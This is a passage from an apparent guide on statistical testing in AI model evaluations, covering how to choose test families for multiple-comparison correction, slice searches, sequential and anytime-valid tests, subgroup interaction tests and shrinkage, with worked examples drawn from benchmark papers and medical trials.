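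## Deciding which tests to correct together

Every correction in the previous section assumes that the family of tests has already been chosen. The cut-off depends on how many tests are in the family, so two evaluators with the same p-values can reach different conclusions if they define the family differently. Under Bonferroni, a p-value of 0.006 is significant in a family of eight tests, where the cut-off is 0.00625, but not in a family of nine, where it is 0.0056. No formula determines which tests belong in a family, so the evaluator has to decide and justify the choice.

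### One paper, three families

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that measures how often a model gives way to an objection. In SycEval's published results, models give way more often when the objection comes before the answer than after it. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two weakest strengths of objection, only the early version names an alternative answer, so they added a late version that also names one. When both versions named an alternative, the timing effect reversed in three of five combinations of model and task format.

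They also moved the formatting instruction. Putting it in the original question instead of the objection raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B, on 36 questions that both models had first answered correctly. The difference between those shifts is an interaction of 26.8 points (p = 0.0059). Whether it remains significant after Holm's correction depends on which tests are corrected together.

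| Family | Tests | Cut-off for the interaction (p = 0.0059) | Cut-off for the timing reversal in Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.0162) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167, passes | 0.025, passes |
| Instruction experiment only | 13 | 0.0042, fails | Not in this family |
| Nearly every comparison in the paper | 41 | 0.0021, fails | 0.0023, fails |

Gupta and colleagues adopt the family of six. They argue that a correction should cover separate claims, and that the widest family sets a stricter threshold for a hypothesis because it was replicated and gives minor controls the same weight as headline results.

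The point about replication is weak. Under Holm's method, a test that passes, such as a successful replication with a small p-value, doesn't tighten the cut-off for the tests after it. In the family of 41, 17 tests pass before the interaction is tested. The interaction fails because of the 23 tests with larger p-values, mostly controls and prompt variations. It would pass if there were no more than seven of these.

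The point about controls is stronger, but it holds only if no result on a control could have become a finding. One of the excluded comparisons measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B of putting the instruction in the question rather than leaving it out. Its p-value was 0.0001, and Gupta and colleagues come close to treating it as a finding when they describe it in an appendix as the strongest effect in that experiment and a second case of two models moving in opposite directions.

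The adopted family also leaves out the one timing comparison of the five that wasn't significant. Adding it would change neither conclusion, though the timing reversal in Qwen2.5-3B would pass only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0162 against a threshold of 0.0167.

Gupta and colleagues say they pre-specified the bounds for their equivalence tests, but they don't say this about the family of tests they correct together. Readers can't rule out that the results influenced that choice. They do publish all three groupings, which is more than most papers report, so readers can judge the choice for themselves.

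Gupta and colleagues write that the choice of which tests to correct together changes whether one result is significant, but the table shows two such changes. Without the reversal in Qwen2.5-3B, the count of reversals falls from three of five to two of five, both from Llama-3.1-8B. The large effects of naming an answer remain significant even in the widest family of tests, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the grouping.

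They didn't correct the p-value of a further experiment, which used free-form answers, because they regard it as a replication of the interaction. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-4B and found a difference of 6.1 points (p = 0.0475). They note that this has the same sign as the first interaction, but the sign depends only on the order of subtraction. Moving the instruction made Llama give way less and had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, the model that had given way less in the first experiment. The result modestly supports the general idea that the instruction's position affects models differently, but it doesn't replicate the original 26.8-point difference.

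### Wider families, narrower families and labels

A family can include comparisons that interest readers more than authors. *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (Srivastava, Dag and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of adapting a language model to many languages, along with the original model. Testing whether adaptation helps takes only seven comparisons, one between each adapted model and the original, but the paper corrected for all 28 pairs of systems. This lowers Holm's first cut-off from 0.0071 to 0.0018, while letting readers pick any two systems and rely on the test result.

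The main results remained significant after correction. Across two training regimes, all fourteen adapted models were significantly worse than the original at reading comprehension, and thirteen were significantly better at predicting the text of translations. However, Srivastava and colleagues corrected separately for each of four benchmarks in each regime, which made eight families of tests. If those families were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 34%.

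Other researchers group tests by the claim they support. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that measures whether a model given a neutral prompt behaves more like it does when told to reason step by step or when told to answer directly. The researchers corrected 16 main results together and put 24 robustness checks in a separate family. Seven of the 16 were significant before Holm's correction and six afterwards.

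The result that lost significance after correction came from a negative control, a set of one-step sums on which the score should be near zero. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.46. Correction normally makes it harder for researchers to support their claims, but here it removed evidence against one of Singh and colleagues' claims. A much smaller family of tests would have had the same effect, as long as it included at least one of the other seven controls, which all have larger p-values. Singh and colleagues rightly add that a non-significant control isn't evidence of a zero score.

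The controls are less reassuring when pooled, because all eight scores are positive. They average about 0.28, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 on the mathematics problems where an effect was expected. If the eight scores were independent, a sign test would give p = 0.008, but they share models and questions, so the evidence is weaker. The score may therefore be slightly too high everywhere, and a correction applied to one cell at a time can't detect a small shift in all of them.

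Some researchers do not correct jointly across a large set of tests and make a weaker claim instead. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, asked three models for advice in nine domains, using Chilean names associated with high or low social status. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not jointly across domains, models and measures, and they call patterns across domains descriptive. Overall effects were small and mostly not significant. The researchers focused on employment, where the effects were largest.

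In that domain, GPT-4o mini gave more positive responses to high-status names and Qwen-2.5 gave more positive responses to low-status ones, both with p below 0.001. For this one measure, nine domains and three models make 27 tests, with a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0019, so both results would stay significant. But the study used about ten measures, which makes about 270 tests and lowers the cut-off to about 0.0002. A reader can't tell from "p below 0.001" whether a result meets it. "Descriptive" is a fair label for this evidence, but it doesn't fit well with Abeliuk and colleagues' conclusion that the case study shows the bias to be "real and detectable".

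*Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) tested whether four models notice what else in an image must change when its text is edited, such as the price when the discount changes. Without guidance, the models found 21% of the necessary changes in the hardest of five categories and 57% in the easiest, a pattern Gui calls statistically robust. Across 19 subtypes, the range was 14% to 87%, but Gui labels most of the ranking exploratory because several subtypes have 21 or fewer items.

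The caution is justified because the gap between the best and worst of many small slices is partly noise. Suppose all 19 subtypes had 20 items and a true rate of 45%. Chance alone would put the best and worst subtypes about 41 points apart if the four models always succeeded or failed together, and about 20 points apart if their results were independent. The observed gap is 73 points, so some of the variation is probably real, but the true gap is likely to be smaller than 73. Gui uses "exploratory" to mean imprecise. More often, the word means that researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. That is a separate problem, and adding items to the same dataset wouldn't solve it.

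### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians and epidemiologists reject routine correction. In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that correction protects against the implausible possibility that chance explains every result. A stricter cut-off also hides some real effects. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

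Thomas Perneger objected in *What's Wrong with Bonferroni Adjustments* (1998) that correcting for multiple tests makes the interpretation of one comparison depend on how many others the researcher ran, even though the data for that comparison are the same. It is also unclear whether to count the tests in the paper, unpublished tests, or tests in later papers on the same data. He proposed instead that researchers describe which tests they ran and why.

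Ralf Bender and Stefan Lange replied in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing* (2001) that whether to correct depends on the purpose of the study. A confirmatory study, which tries to establish claims stated in advance, needs correction if it tests several of them. An exploratory study does not, provided that researchers label its significant results as exploratory. They added that many of the complaints about correction are about Bonferroni in particular, and that other methods lose less statistical power.

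Rothman's point about implausible null hypotheses partly applies to AI evaluations, since two different models are rarely exactly equal on any slice. But evaluators can still get the direction of the gap wrong or greatly exaggerate its size, and both errors become more likely when they pick the most striking of many noisy slices. Perneger's remedy works if readers can see every test. If a release note mentions only the two languages in which a model improved, readers have no way to discount the result.

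It is also reasonable for the significance of the Swahili result to depend on the other tests. A correction raises the standard for announcing a language that the evaluator picked from ten because it had the lowest p-value, while leaving the evidence about Swahili unchanged. This suggests that the family should contain every test whose significant result would have led the evaluator to make the same kind of claim. If any of the ten languages could have been the headline, all ten tests belong in the family, but a test of whether the grading script works does not.

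Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed a different solution in 2012. They fit all the slices in one multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and argue that this usually makes correction unnecessary. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on average over ten slices and by 7 points in the best one. Each slice has 200 questions and a standard error of 2.7 points, and the true leads vary between slices with a standard deviation of 1 point. The slice's own result then gets a weight of

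1² / (1² + 2.7²) ≈ 0.12

and the estimate for the best slice becomes 2 + 0.12 × 5, or 2.6 points. This deals directly with exaggeration. It depends on the estimated variation between slices, however, and ten slices provide only a rough estimate of that.

### Slices found by searching

The families so far consist of slices defined in advance. An evaluator can also search for slices where a model does badly by combining question labels, and the number of candidates grows quickly. If every question has six labels with five possible values each, there are 30 slices defined by one label, 375 by two and 2,500 by three.

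When many slices are tested, the one with the largest observed difference looks extreme even if there is no real difference. The table assumes that A and B are equally good on every slice, that the slices are independent, and that each has 200 questions with 15% discordant pairs. The last column is for an evaluator who reports the five slices with the smallest p-values and applies a Bonferroni correction to only those five, with a cut-off of 0.01.

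| Candidate slices | Typical lead for A in its best slice | Chance of a false positive after correcting for only five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 points | 10% |
| 100 | 6.9 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 8.9 points | Almost 100% |

The correction fails because the evaluator selected the five slices by their results from a larger set of candidates. With 100 candidates, the cut-off has to be 0.0005, whether the evaluator reports five slices or one. Searched slices usually overlap, which makes the best one somewhat less extreme than in the table. If the search is automatic, the permutation test from the previous section can account for this, provided the evaluator reruns the entire search after every shuffle.

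The number of tests run can also understate the number of comparisons when a person looks through the results to choose what to test. Gelman and Eric Loken described how a researcher can run a single test and still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because different data would have suggested a different test. For example, an evaluator who notices a weak score on legal questions and tests only that slice has informally compared it with all the others.

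### Fixing the plan in advance

Pre-registration removes this freedom. Before seeing any results, the evaluator publishes a dated plan that names the slices, the measure, the expected direction of each effect, the test, the family of tests to correct together and the number of questions. Any other analysis in the report is exploratory. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend choosing measures in advance because researchers who try many can otherwise report only those that show a difference. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed set of measures to register.

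In the reanalysis of public leaderboards discussed earlier, Kotawala followed part of this approach by declaring two families before looking at the p-values, one of comparisons between neighbours in the ranking and one of all pairs. This is better than choosing a family afterwards, but readers can verify that the families came first only if there is an independent record, such as a time-stamped registration. Pre-registration is also less convincing for old benchmarks, because an evaluator may already know how the models score on them.

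### Testing the slice again

Evaluators can't include a slice in their plan if nobody has thought of it yet. The usual way to handle such slices is to search for them in one dataset and test the findings on another. If the evaluator selects five slices to test on new questions that weren't used in the search, a correction for five tests is valid, no matter how many candidates the search covered.

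Testing only five slices also requires fewer questions. With 15% discordant pairs, detecting a true 7-point effect at 80% power takes about 350 questions per slice when correcting for five tests, or 1,750 in total. Testing all 100 candidates would take about 550 per slice, or 55,000 in total. The lead observed in the search is probably larger than the true effect, so it is a poor basis for choosing the sample size. If the true effect is 4 points, each of the five slices needs about 1,100 questions.

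Srivastava and colleagues show how much a ranking can change after selection. They call their first two stages exploratory because they used the same data to choose configurations and to compare them. They trained 22 configurations on ten languages, ranked them, and promoted the top five to longer runs on 96 and 200 languages. The configuration that had ranked first came third of the five in both sets of runs. The correlation with the original order was 0.30 for 96 languages and −0.10 for 200, although five configurations are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

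Luck in the first stage may explain part of this, since the leading configurations were close together. The training conditions also changed, so a configuration could have been the best on ten languages without being the best on 200. The new runs therefore tested whether the ranking held in larger-scale training, which is a more demanding test than repeating the comparison under the same conditions.

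A held-out set loses its value if evaluators repeatedly reuse it. In each round of searching and checking, they keep some slices and models because these happen to suit the set's particular questions.

### Error budgets for automated search

When a tool tests slices one after another, the total number of tests is often unknown in advance, so the tool can't divide 0.05 by it. Alpha-investing, a method Dean Foster and Robert Stine published in 2008, instead gives the search a budget for false positives.

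1. Start with a budget of, for example, 0.0475.
2. Choose a cut-off a for the next slice, small enough that the budget can cover a possible loss of a/(1 − a).
3. If the slice isn't significant, subtract a/(1 − a) from the budget.
4. If it is significant, add 0.05.
5. Stop when the budget runs out.

With a cut-off of 0.01, a failure on the first slice lowers the budget to 0.037. A success on the second raises it to 0.087, which allows further tests. Starting with four failures at this cut-off leaves too little budget for a fifth test at 0.01. The method controls the expected number of false positives divided by the sum of the expected number of discoveries and a constant just below one. This ratio is closely related to the false discovery rate.

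Yeounoh Chung and colleagues used alpha-investing in Slice Finder (2019), a tool that looks for large, easily described slices on which a model performs unusually badly. Early significant results allow less strict thresholds for later tests, so it makes sense to test the most plausible slices first. The method's error guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier results. Tests on overlapping slices of the same dataset may not meet this condition, and a search that uses the observed gaps to decide what to test next does not. A flagged slice is still worth testing on new questions, even if its p-value isn't reliable enough for a published claim.

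### Looking more than once

The number of tests can also grow over time. An evaluator might look at the results after every few hundred questions and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Each look is another opportunity for a difference to be significant by chance. The table shows what happens with equally spaced looks when A and B are equally good, along with constant cut-offs of the kind Stuart Pocock published for medical trials in 1977.

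| Looks | Chance of a false positive with a cut-off of 0.05 each time | Cut-off that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

With no limit on the number of looks, the evaluator would eventually find a significant difference between two equal models.

Leaderboards have a related problem because the family of comparisons grows with each new model. A table of ten models has 45 pairs, and an eleventh model adds ten more. These are new comparisons on the same questions, not repeated checks of one comparison. One solution is to reserve part of the error rate for future models, for example by giving the k-th new model a share of 0.05/(k × (k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 0.05. The first new model gets 0.025 for all its comparisons and the tenth gets 0.00045, so later models face a much stricter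 threshold.

### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test allows an evaluator to check the results after every question and stop at any point, without a preset schedule. One way to build such a test is as a series of bets on the discordant pairs.

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Each time A alone is right, multiply the stake by 1.1. Each time B alone is right, multiply it by 0.9.
3. Declare A better if the stake ever reaches 20.

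If the models are equally good, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so the bets are fair. In a fair game, a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false positive rate therefore stays at or below 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results.

In the running example, A wins 170 discordant pairs and B wins 130, which gives p = 0.021 in an ordinary test. The stake after those 300 bets is 1.1¹⁷⁰ × 0.9¹³⁰, or about 12. Even the best multipliers, chosen with hindsight, would raise the stake only to about 14.5, so the evaluator would have to continue with more questions. Doing so after seeing the result is valid here but not in an ordinary test. Nobody knows the best multipliers in advance, so practical versions average over many possible bets.

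Kotawala applied a test of this kind to the leaderboards. On MMLU-Pro, it required 2.15 times as many questions and left five of the nine pairs of neighbouring models unresolved instead of four. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it left 14 of 40 pairs unresolved instead of 11, the same number as a Bonferroni correction. Kotawala considers this match a coincidence, because the test corrects for repeated looks at the data and Bonferroni corrects for many comparisons.

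The additional MMLU-Pro pair is the fifth and sixth models, which differ by 1.88 points. An ordinary exact test gives p = 0.000058, which is strong evidence of a difference, but the benchmark is slightly too short for 80% power under the stricter test. The factor of 2.15 implies that a gap must be about 3.3 standard errors to be significant under that test and about 4.1 to count as resolved. Kotawala writes that the data fail to cross the stricter threshold, but by this arithmetic the pair's gap of 4.0 standard errors crosses it and falls just short of the power target.

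The count of five applies if questions keep arriving or if someone can stop the evaluation early. Kotawala's reason for using an anytime-valid test is that new models keep arriving, but such a test for one pair of models doesn't control errors across a growing number of pairs, and MMLU-Pro has a fixed set of 12,032 questions. The ordinary count of four is appropriate for a benchmark that everyone runs once in full.

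An anytime-valid test can save questions when a difference is clear. Kotawala simulated a pair of models with a true gap of 2.4 points, for which an ordinary test needs 2,362 questions. Sample runs of the anytime-valid test reached significance after about 1,000 to 5,000 questions. An evaluator who can commit to a schedule can limit the extra questions, since five planned looks with Pocock's cut-off raise the maximum number by only about 23%.

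## Testing whether subgroups differ from one another

Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points in Greek and by 1 point in Thai, each with a standard error of 1.2 points. Tested against zero, the Greek lead has a p-value of 0.012 and the Thai lead has a p-value of 0.40. Because these tests don't compare the two leads with each other, an evaluator can't conclude from them that A is better in Greek but not in Thai, or that its advantage depends on the language.

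That comparison is a test of the interaction, the difference between the two effects:

- difference between the leads: 3 − 1 = 2 points
- standard error: √(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.70 points
- z = 2/1.70 = 1.18, so p ≈ 0.24

The 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points, so A's lead may be much larger in Greek, the same in both languages, or slightly larger in Thai.

This mistake is easy to make even when there is no interaction. If A has the same true lead in both languages and each test has 50% power, exactly one result will be significant half the time. With 80% power, this happens 32% of the time.

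The p-values can be much further apart than 0.04 and 0.06. Andrew Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, with one of 0.005, which they would call strong evidence. The corresponding z values are 1.28 and 2.81. If the two experiments are the same size, the difference between their estimates has a z of only 1.08, or p ≈ 0.28.

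It is also a mistake to conclude that two subgroups don't differ because neither shows a significant effect. If A leads by 2 points in one language and trails by 2 in another, with the same standard errors, neither result is significant (p ≈ 0.10 for each), but the interaction, a 4-point difference between the effects, has a p-value of 0.018.

### Two groups or many

For two independent groups, the interaction test is

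z = (effect 1 − effect 2) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the Thai questions are translations of the Greek ones, the two leads aren't independent, so the evaluator should subtract A's Thai lead from its Greek lead on each question and run the paired test on the differences. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two leads, the standard error falls from 1.70 to 1.2 points and p from 0.24 to 0.10. To test whether one group is unusual, the evaluator should compare it with all the other groups combined rather than with the overall average, which already includes it.

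With more than two groups, Cochran's Q can test whether any of the effects differ, as it does for benchmarks in a pooled analysis. Suppose A and B answer separate questions in six languages, each with a standard error of 1.2 points.

| Language | A's lead | p-value for that lead |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.0 points | 0.012 |
| Hindi | 2.5 | 0.037 |
| Polish | 2.0 | 0.096 |
| Thai | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 0.68 |
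| Welsh | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The leads average 1.5 points, and Q is 4.9. On a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of languages, this gives p ≈ 0.43.

The average lead has a p-value of 0.002, so A is better overall, but these results give no good evidence that its lead varies by language. They don't show that the lead is constant either, because Q has little power with so few groups.

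A more specific prediction makes the test more powerful. If the evaluator had predicted before seeing the results that A's lead would shrink from each language in the table to the next, a test for a steady decline would give p ≈ 0.028. Sorting the languages by their results and then testing for a decline would be meaningless.

An interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harmful responses in two languages, from 4% to 2% in the first and from 1% to 0.5% in the second. The improvement is four times as large in the first language in percentage points, but the same in both as a ratio. The evaluator should choose the scale in advance and report the original rates so that readers can calculate the other comparison.

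### Why interactions need so much data

Suppose a benchmark's N questions are split evenly between two subgroups, such as two languages, and σ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences between A and B.

- The average effect uses all N questions, so its standard error is σ/√N.
- Each half has N/2 questions, so the variance of its effect is 2σ²/N.
- The variance of the difference between the halves is the sum of those two variances, 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.

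The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect with the same power requires halving that standard error, which takes four times as many questions. An interaction half as large takes sixteen times as many questions as the average effect. The table shows these question counts for the running example, where a 2-point average effect needs about 2,900 questions for 80% power.

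| A's true lead in each half | Interaction | Total questions for 80% power | Power with 2,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 points | 4 points | 2,900 | 80% |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 11,700 | 29% |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 47,000 | About 10% |

Gelman derives the factor of sixteen in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He considers the bottom row a reasonable default because an effect that deserves to be called general probably doesn't vary much between groups. He acknowledges that this is an assumption and that an effect can sometimes occur in only one group.

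Low power also exaggerates the interactions that reach significance. In the bottom row, the standard error with 2,900 questions is 1.4 points, so an observed interaction has to exceed 2.8 points to be significant. Significant interactions in the right direction average about 3.5 points, more than three times the true value. Gelman advises researchers in this position to stop looking for significant interactions and accept the uncertainty.

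Detecting an interaction takes even more questions when one group is small. If one group supplies 10% of the questions, detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 32,600 questions instead of 11,700. Adding questions only to the larger group would hardly help, since the smaller one contributes most of the error.

Researchers often establish an effect in one group, then run a follow-up to show that it disappears in another. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, a follow-up with the same number of people per cell has only 51% power if the original study had 80%. Reaching 80% power takes twice as many people per cell, or four times as many in total, because the follow-up has twice as many cells. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, the follow-up to a 100-person study needs 800 people. Data Colada suggests that many published interactions "worked" because researchers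 tried several analyses or compared a significant result with a non-significant one.

### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known demonstration of a false subgroup finding comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 that tested treatments for suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) gives the results for a month of daily aspirin. Of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin, 804 (9.4%) died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 (11.8%) of the 8,600 assigned to placebo. The proportional reduction was 23%, with a p-value below 0.000001.

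To show how unreliable subgroup results can be, the researchers also divided the patients by astrological sign.

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 | Not significant |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 | p below 0.000001 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | p below 0.000001 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, and an interaction test wouldn't have exposed the mistake. *astrology aspirin and your heart* quotes the original paper's estimates of a 9% increase in deaths for those two signs (standard error 13) and a 28% reduction for the others (standard error 5). These estimates differ by 37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14, which gives z ≈ 2.7 and p ≈ 0.008.

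That p-value is misleading because the researchers had deliberately looked at all 12 signs and combined the two least promising. A Bonferroni correction for the 66 possible pairs of signs raises p to about 0.5. The range of results was also close to what chance would produce. If the true benefit were the same for everyone, then with about 1,400 patients per sign, the worst sign would typically show almost no benefit and the best would show about 40% fewer deaths. In the trial, the results ranged from no apparent benefit to half as many deaths among Capricorns.

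Similar findings have affected how patients are treated. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. A subgroup analysis suggested that women didn't benefit, although only 179 of the 585 patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for preventing strokes after such attacks in men only, and didn't include women until 1998.

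### How medicine judges a subgroup claim

Medical researchers now have a standard checklist for these claims. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, had experts select from them and tested drafts on 17 users. The result, called ICEMAN, has five core questions for a single randomised trial:

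1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few possible subgroup variables, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the variable is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

Each question has four possible answers, from definitely less credible to definitely more credible. For the interaction test, the answers depend on p-value thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The user then rates overall credibility from very low (a probability below 25% that the difference is real) to high (a probability above 75%).

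The p-value answers the third question and counts no more than the other answers. The star-sign result has a fairly low p-value (p ≈ 0.008), but nobody had predicted it, no earlier evidence supported it, and the researchers picked it from 12 signs. A predicted difference with good earlier evidence and a p-value of 0.04 would be more credible.

These questions apply to AI evaluations with little change. The fifth is relevant when an evaluator suspects that a model does worse on long prompts. The evaluator should analyze prompt length itself, because dividing prompts into "short" and "long" discards information and lets the evaluator choose the cut-off. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* makes the same point about medical data. The version of ICEMAN for meta-analyses also includes a question about whether the groups come from the same trials. In an AI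 evaluation, if the English results come from one benchmark and the Thai results from another, differences between the benchmarks may explain the gap.

Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they don't know how well the ratings predict replication, because researchers very rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. Attempts to do so have had mixed results. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes two findings from pooled trials. A later trial confirmed the first, which suggested that the clot-dissolving drug alteplase works between 3 and 4.5 hours after a stroke. The second suggested that glyceryl trinitrate works within six hours, but a later trial of early treatment did not confirm it.

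Peto suggests studying an outcome that is more common than the main one, such as cancer recurrence instead of death. A safety evaluator could similarly compare groups on minor policy violations as well as severe ones, provided both have the same likely causes. Peto also recommends using the overall result as a guide to each subgroup and giving little weight to the subgroup's own result, and shrinkage is a way to calculate that weight.

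### Shrinking one slice by hand

Gelman, Hill and Yajima proposed a multilevel (or hierarchical) model, which treats the true effects in different slices as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. The noisier a slice's result, the more the model pulls it towards the average.

Suppose a developer tests a new model against the old one in 20 languages. The average change is +2 points, and the true changes vary between languages with a standard deviation (τ) of 1.5 points. In Swahili, the measured change is −4 points on 200 questions, with a standard error of 2.7.

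1. Calculate the weight for Swahili's own result: τ²/(τ² + SE²) = 2.25/(2.25 + 7.29) = 0.24.
2. Find how far that result is from the average: −4 − 2 = −6 points.
3. Move that share of the distance away from the average: 2 + 0.24 × (−6) = 0.6 points.
4. Multiply the standard error by the square root of the weight to get the remaining uncertainty: 2.7 × √0.24 = 1.3 points.

The estimated change in Swahili is now +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.0 to 3.2, and the probability that the new model is worse in Swahili is about 33%. These figures are reasonable if the developer noticed Swahili because it had the worst result. With this much noise, the worst of 20 languages would typically show a change of about −3.8 points even if nothing unusual had happened in any of them.

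With few slices, the estimate of τ may be far too low. In the six-language example, the observed leads varied no more than expected by chance, so the usual random-effects formula gives τ = 0. Every language would then get the same estimate of 1.5 points, which is too confident. A Bayesian model avoids this by averaging over plausible values of τ.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reviews these methods for trials with about 10 to 30 predefined subgroups. It cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrunken estimates can predict results better than ordinary ones, and simulations in which the shrunken estimates had much smaller squared errors. Some models handle one variable at a time, such as age and then sex. Others estimate all the subgroup effects together, which would suit a benchmark divided by both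 language and topic.

### When shrinkage hides a real harm

Shrinkage reduces noise but biases each estimate towards the average. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the condition for the extreme case of replacing a slice's result with the average. This improves the estimate, in expected squared error, only if the true effect is less than one standard error from the average. For the partial weighting used here, the same algebra gives a wider limit:

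(true effect − average)² < SE² + 2 × τ²

In the Swahili example, shrinkage helps if the true change is within 3.4 points of the average, that is, between −1.4 and +5.4 points. Most languages will have true changes in that range, and for them shrinkage makes false alarms less likely. Across all languages, it cuts the typical error from 2.7 points to about 1.3.

But suppose a fault in the new model lowers its Swahili accuracy by 4 points. The shrunken estimate would still average +0.6 points, which is 4.6 points too high. The developer would see a small improvement while users got worse answers. With 2,000 Swahili questions, the weight would rise to 0.75 and the estimate would average −2.5 points, so the harm would be visible. Small groups are at the greatest risk because they usually have the fewest questions, so shrinkage affects their estimates most.

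An ordinary test doesn't solve the problem, because a 4-point drop on 200 questions has a p-value of 0.14. The safest response is to publish the raw and shrunken estimates together and write more Swahili questions. A 33% chance of harm is a good reason to write them, but not enough to announce a deterioration.

A better model can also reduce the bias. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a calibrated version that shrinks estimates less when subgroups differ widely, and a clustered version that groups similar subgroups and shrinks estimates only within each cluster. If the fault affects several African languages, the clustered version could move Swahili's estimate towards their average instead of the average over all 20 languages. It wouldn't help if Swahili were the only language affected.

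### Studies of languages and user groups

Some recent studies test the differences between groups directly. *DEPART*, the study of seven models in dozens of languages, ranked the languages separately for each model on each benchmark of understanding or reasoning, then used a Friedman test to check whether the rankings agreed more than they would by chance. The agreement was significant on every benchmark, ranging from 0.31 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

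*DEPART* then grouped the languages into five tiers by how much data exists for them. Average scores rose from 42% in the lowest tier to 70% in the highest. For both understanding and reasoning, all ten comparisons between tiers were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. *DEPART* says that scores nearly double from the lowest tier to the highest in both categories, but its averages nearly double only for reasoning (38% to 71%). For understanding, they rise from 43% to 68%.

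The gap between tiers is large and consistent, but the p-values are probably too small because each language contributes scores from several models and benchmarks, and those scores aren't independent. Contrary to the paper's claim, agreement between models doesn't rule out sampling noise, because all seven answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of Thai questions, or a poor translation, would lower Thai in every ranking.

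In *DEPART*'s hierarchical model, languages differed from the average with a standard deviation of 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. Features such as script, language family and resource tier explained 79% of the variance for understanding and 92% for reasoning, so the unexplained standard deviations were about 3.6 and 2.5 points. An evaluator can shrink each language's score towards the score its features predict, which is another way to avoid hiding a harm.

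Comparisons between demographic groups also need to separate significance from size. *SONIC-O1* (2026), a benchmark of models that process audio and video, compared results across race and gender with at least 100 cases per group. It reports the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when neither group tends to score higher. A value of 0.2 means that, ignoring ties, a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other 60% of the time. On summarisation, the gap between Black and Asian participants was significant for every model, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.36. Among recordings on the same topic, the gap persisted for five of the eight models. On another task, most racial differences were significant but had correlations below 0.1. *SONIC-O1* calls these differences negligible and attributes their significance to the large samples.

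*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of life-story interviews by three models and tested for differences between groups. With Qwen-7B, summaries of Black men's interviews were significantly less similar in meaning to the originals than those for every other group. With Llama-3B, summaries for white men scored higher than those for Black men and Black women. These tests support claims about group differences within one model, but claiming that the models differ in bias would require testing the interaction between model and group. The charts show 83% confidence intervals, which make group differences easier to judge by eye because two such intervals stop overlapping at about p = 0.05 when the estimates are independent and have similar standard errors.

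Abeliuk and colleagues' study of Chilean names shows the risk of comparing subgroups without an interaction test. In GPT-4o mini's employment advice, high-status names received more complex sentences than low-status names, by 0.33 standard deviations. Splitting the data by gender gave a difference of 0.69 standard deviations for men (p < 0.001) and a non-significant difference for women. Abeliuk and colleagues say that the split changes the profile of the effects, but they describe no test of whether the effect differs between men and women.

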